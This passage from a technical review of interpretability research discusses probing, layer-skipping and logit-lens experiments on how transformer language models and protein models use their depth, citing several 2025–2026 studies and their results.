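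They also removed properties at earlier layers and let the rest of the network run, and found that the probe's accuracy did not show where the information mattered. When the word was visible, a probe could read the 12 parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing them did by far the most harm late in the network, with a loss of about 41 points at layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, the important layers were the last one and those around layer 3, although the probe was accurate only toward the end.

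A small effect at an early layer is ambiguous, however, because later layers can rebuild the removed information. When the word was visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points after a removal in the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after a removal in the second half. The early layers may have kept the information in a nonlinear form, or other tokens may have supplied it again. A removal can also take out features that only correlate with the property, so Elazar and colleagues advise caution about causal conclusions.

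### When the probe picks the wrong direction

An intervention can also fail because the probe has chosen a poor direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in linear regression. Along each principal direction of the hidden states, the probe's weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates the probe. With λ/n = 0.1 they are 0.45 and 0.01.

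Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved accordingly. The squared error was 13.7 with an unregularised probe, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with a regularised probe and 6.4 with a direction trained to change the output. The unregularised probe fitted the birth years best, but part of that advantage must be overfitting, since they measured the fit on the training data, with only about two examples per dimension. They chose the regularisation penalty by how well the intervention worked, so regularisation alone doesn't guarantee a direction that the network uses.

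A probe direction that affects a model's behaviour can still include parts the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Over five resamples of the data, the first two figures were closer, at 10.5% and 5.9%.

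### How much later layers depend on earlier ones

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer as a whole matters to the layers after it, rather than the effect of removing one property. In their main experiments, they ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems.

They first measured the size of each layer's update relative to the hidden state. This ratio stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially in the attention blocks, and rose again in the last few layers. They also computed the cosine between each update and the hidden state it modifies. A negative cosine means the layer partly erases what is there, a positive cosine means it strengthens what is there, and a cosine of zero means it writes something new. The cosine was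 positive for a short stretch near the start, then mostly negative until the middle of the network, where it abruptly turned positive. The cosine between neighbouring hidden states was very high throughout, so that measure alone would have shown little of this change.

The sign of the cosine is only a loose guide to whether a layer erases or strengthens features. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine doesn't reveal a new feature if the layer also erases or strengthens an old one. They also didn't subtract the mean, so the sign could partly reflect a direction that all inputs share.

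Their interventions are stronger evidence. They skipped one layer s and measured how much the update of each later layer ℓ changed:

‖u(ℓ) − u′(ℓ)‖ / ‖u(ℓ)‖

Here u(ℓ) is the normal update and u′(ℓ) the update after the skip. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that a rare dependence would show up. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a lot, but skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers were still about as important to the output as the early ones. These late layers seem to make useful contributions largely independently of one another, which fits the robustness to swapping that Lad and colleagues found.

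In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. Some decline with depth is expected, because a layer can influence other tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. But that doesn't explain why the effect drops sharply around the middle of the network. The logit lens's distribution began to approach the final one at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and computes little that later tokens can reuse.

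They say this seems wasteful because most tasks depend only on the few most probable tokens. However, among 132 language models, deeper ones performed better even after accounting for width. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) adds that a layer's apparent importance varies greatly with the evaluation metric, so a layer with little effect on later tokens may still matter by other measures.

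The location of the change depends on the measure too. Hu and colleagues repeated these tests on Qwen2.5 models, with a numerical criterion for each. In the 64-layer model, on everyday language questions, the cosine changed sign at layer 43. The logit lens's KL divergence fell below half its maximum only at layer 60, and its top five tokens first overlapped with the final five by more than 30% at layer 61. The thresholds are arbitrary, and the layers they identify are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the KL criterion gave layer 1 on one task and layers 20 and 24 on two others. Still, the 17-layer gap between the cosine and KL results is hard to reconcile with a single transition that all the measures detect.

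### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a network solves a problem in steps, each step needs the result of the one before, so problems with more steps should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e(ℓ) to later tokens:

d = Σ ℓ e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

With 20 examples per level, the score didn't rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of graded mathematics problems, or with the number of facts to combine on MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions. Another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state to show how far through the layers the network still needs that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layer, and those for later steps didn't stay important any longer than the others.

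They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 48-layer Qwen2.5 model from those of a 28-layer one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. We would expect this from gradual refinement, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

Qwen 3 32B behaved differently from the other models tested. All its layers made sizeable updates, and the late ones mattered more than the early ones. Its early layers hardly built on each other's results from previous tokens. They seemed only to accumulate information, which the network began to combine around layer 40 of 64. A single layer moved most of this information to later tokens. Even in this model, the late layers had a reduced effect on later tokens, and the depth score didn't rise with difficulty.

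Training may partly explain this fixed use of depth. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps. The effect was clearest in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and when the loss covered only the answers, not the unpredictable questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had a much more superficial effect, mostly confined to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

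### Family stories with two to ten steps

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question with tighter control over difficulty. The models read short stories about family relations. In one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. The story ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the next word should be "daughter". This story needs two relations, or hops, and the hardest stories in the main test need ten. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to find it in one pass through the layers.

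The logit lens showed when the right answer appeared at the last token, and patching showed when information moved between tokens. Patching meant changing one relation in a story, say from "brother" to "uncle", and then restoring the original hidden state at a single token and layer. If restoring the state at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer, the information has already moved to other tokens. It has reached the last token once restoring the state there brings back the original answer.

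| Models | Does the answer appear later for longer stories? | Do more layers combine information for longer stories? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, smaller | mostly no | generally yes |
| Pretrained, several of the largest | yes, by several layers | generally yes |
| Fine-tuned in the attention blocks only | no | yes |
| Fine-tuned in full | yes, especially in larger models | yes, over much more of the network |

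The pretrained models had up to 14 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned ones were versions of GPT-2 and Pythia. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops. The models changed only in their attention blocks handled these longer stories without losing accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had already used all their depth for the training stories, leaving none for the longer ones.

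This conflicts only partly with the earlier results. Curth and colleagues found the same decline in the size of updates in most pretrained models, and the same shift toward updates that strengthen the existing state. Their results were mixed when they used these measures to look for effects of difficulty. They think Hu and colleagues missed the adaptation by averaging over many tokens and defining difficulty loosely.

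The depth score is an average layer number, so it can also stay flat when a model uses more of its depth for harder problems. Importance spread evenly over layers 10 to 20 gives a score of 15, and so does importance spread evenly over layers 5 to 25. If only the start of the range moves earlier, the score falls, even though the range is wider. In the pretrained models, longer stories generally did make information leave the changed word at an earlier layer.

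Ten-hop family stories are also about five times as long as two-hop ones, so models might start combining information earlier in them simply because there are more sentences. Adding irrelevant sentences to the short stories would separate length from difficulty. When Curth and colleagues used a wider variety of relations, information no longer reached the last token earlier in longer stories.

### A correct count that does not reach the output

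Letter counting, which came up earlier, is a case in which probe and lens curves point in opposite directions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with 1, 2 and 3 equally often the right answer. The results for Qwen2.5-3B show what happens to the count on the way to the output:

| Position and depth | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
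| Single tokens, first layers | probe for the letter count in the token | over 90% |
| Last token of the word, most layers | probe for the count in the whole word | over 80% |
| Last token of the prompt, all layers | probe for the count in the whole word | under 80% |
| Second-to-last layer, feed-forward block | logit lens | about 4 points toward the wrong answer |
| Last layer, attention | logit lens | about 9 points toward the wrong answer |
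| Last layer, feed-forward block | logit lens | about 8 points toward the wrong answer |

Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", whereas Llama-3.2-3B chose among the numbers almost at random. In the Llama model, the last feed-forward block shifted the output about 7.5 points toward the wrong answer, while the attention before it had almost no effect. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed similar patterns.

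The probe curve suggests that the problem is solved in the early layers, but on the lens curve the wrong answer moves ahead of the correct one in the last two layers. This difference is weak evidence that the network suppresses a correct answer, partly because the probe is most accurate at the word's position, while the lens is applied at the end of the prompt.

Patching gives some evidence of how the information travels. The researchers ran a prompt with a different word or letter, then inserted hidden states from the original prompt. From the middle layers onward, information moved from the word to later tokens, but no single attention layer carried much of it. Restoring the original output of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made the right answer less likely. The paper places this head in the final layer, which it numbers 32, although Curth and colleagues list the model as having 36 layers.

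The patching and lens results also come from different prompts. The researchers patched only prompts on which the model favoured the right count, while the lens curves cover only prompts it answered wrongly. A head that lowers the right answer's score in the first group may not cause the errors in the second.

Amnesic probing would be a more direct test. If removing the count from the representation at the word left the model's answers unchanged, the model wasn't using it, however accurately a probe could read it. Researchers could also disable the late blocks on prompts that the model gets wrong. If the model then gave the right count, those blocks must have been suppressing an answer that was ready for output. If the model only became less certain, the blocks were probably adding a preference for "1" to a state with little usable information about the count.

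### The same tests on protein models

Tests on protein language models, which predict amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) instead of words, can show whether these patterns are specific to language. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied the layer-skipping test to 26 models from seven families. Many of these models fill in hidden amino acids using context from both sides, so they have no "later tokens" on which to measure the effect. For these models, the researchers hid 15% of the positions, skipped a layer at only some positions, and measured the effect on hidden positions where they had not skipped the layer.

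In most model families, skipping early-to-middle layers changed the later computation much more than skipping late ones, and the difference grew with model size. In the largest ESM2 model, a 15-billion-parameter protein model trained to predict masked amino acids, many layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. The tuned lens's distribution gradually approached the final one. This pattern can therefore appear in models that aren't trained to predict the next word.

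Siji and colleagues also read predictions from each layer and compared them with 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. In ESM2, these predictions hardly improved over the first half of the network, yet skipping layers in that half often disrupted later layers the most. A layer can be essential to the computation even when the network's output step extracts almost nothing useful from it. Siji and colleagues applied the output step without a learned correction, so the lack of early improvement may partly reflect early layers using different coordinates from the final layer.

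Two families departed from the pattern. In ProGen3, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, the contrast between early and late layers didn't grow with model size. In ESM3, the earliest layers had the weakest effects, and most of the improvement in predictions came after about 60% of the depth. ESM3 was trained on the sequences and three-dimensional structures of proteins. Its hidden states for the two kinds of input were similar up to about that depth and then diverged. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two into a common form before the main computation begins. Where the change happens therefore seems to depend on what the model has to do with its input, and it need not be in the middle of the network.

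### Which claims about a smooth path survive

The evidence supports the claim that late layers gradually improve the prediction for the current token well. Skipping these layers changes the output, and lens predictions approach the final distribution across them. The stronger claim that every layer takes the same kind of small step doesn't hold up, because in most of the models later layers and tokens depend on information from early layers but mostly not on information from late ones.

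It is less clear whether the late layers correct one another's errors, as iterative inference suggests. Suppose a score has to reach 10 and now stands at 4. If each layer closes half the remaining gap, the next two add 3 and 1.5. If we skip the first, the second adds 3, twice its normal update. A layer with a fixed update of 1.5 would still add 1.5 after the skip. Both kinds of layer produce a smoothly rising curve, but late layers depend only weakly on one another, which looks more like fixed updates.

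That doesn't rule out correction, because Jastrzębski and colleagues found that only a small part of each update points toward a lower loss. If that part is a tenth of the update's length and doubles after a skip, the whole update changes by only about 10% and would look nearly independent of the skip. Measuring the change only along the direction that lowers the loss could distinguish correction from near-independence.
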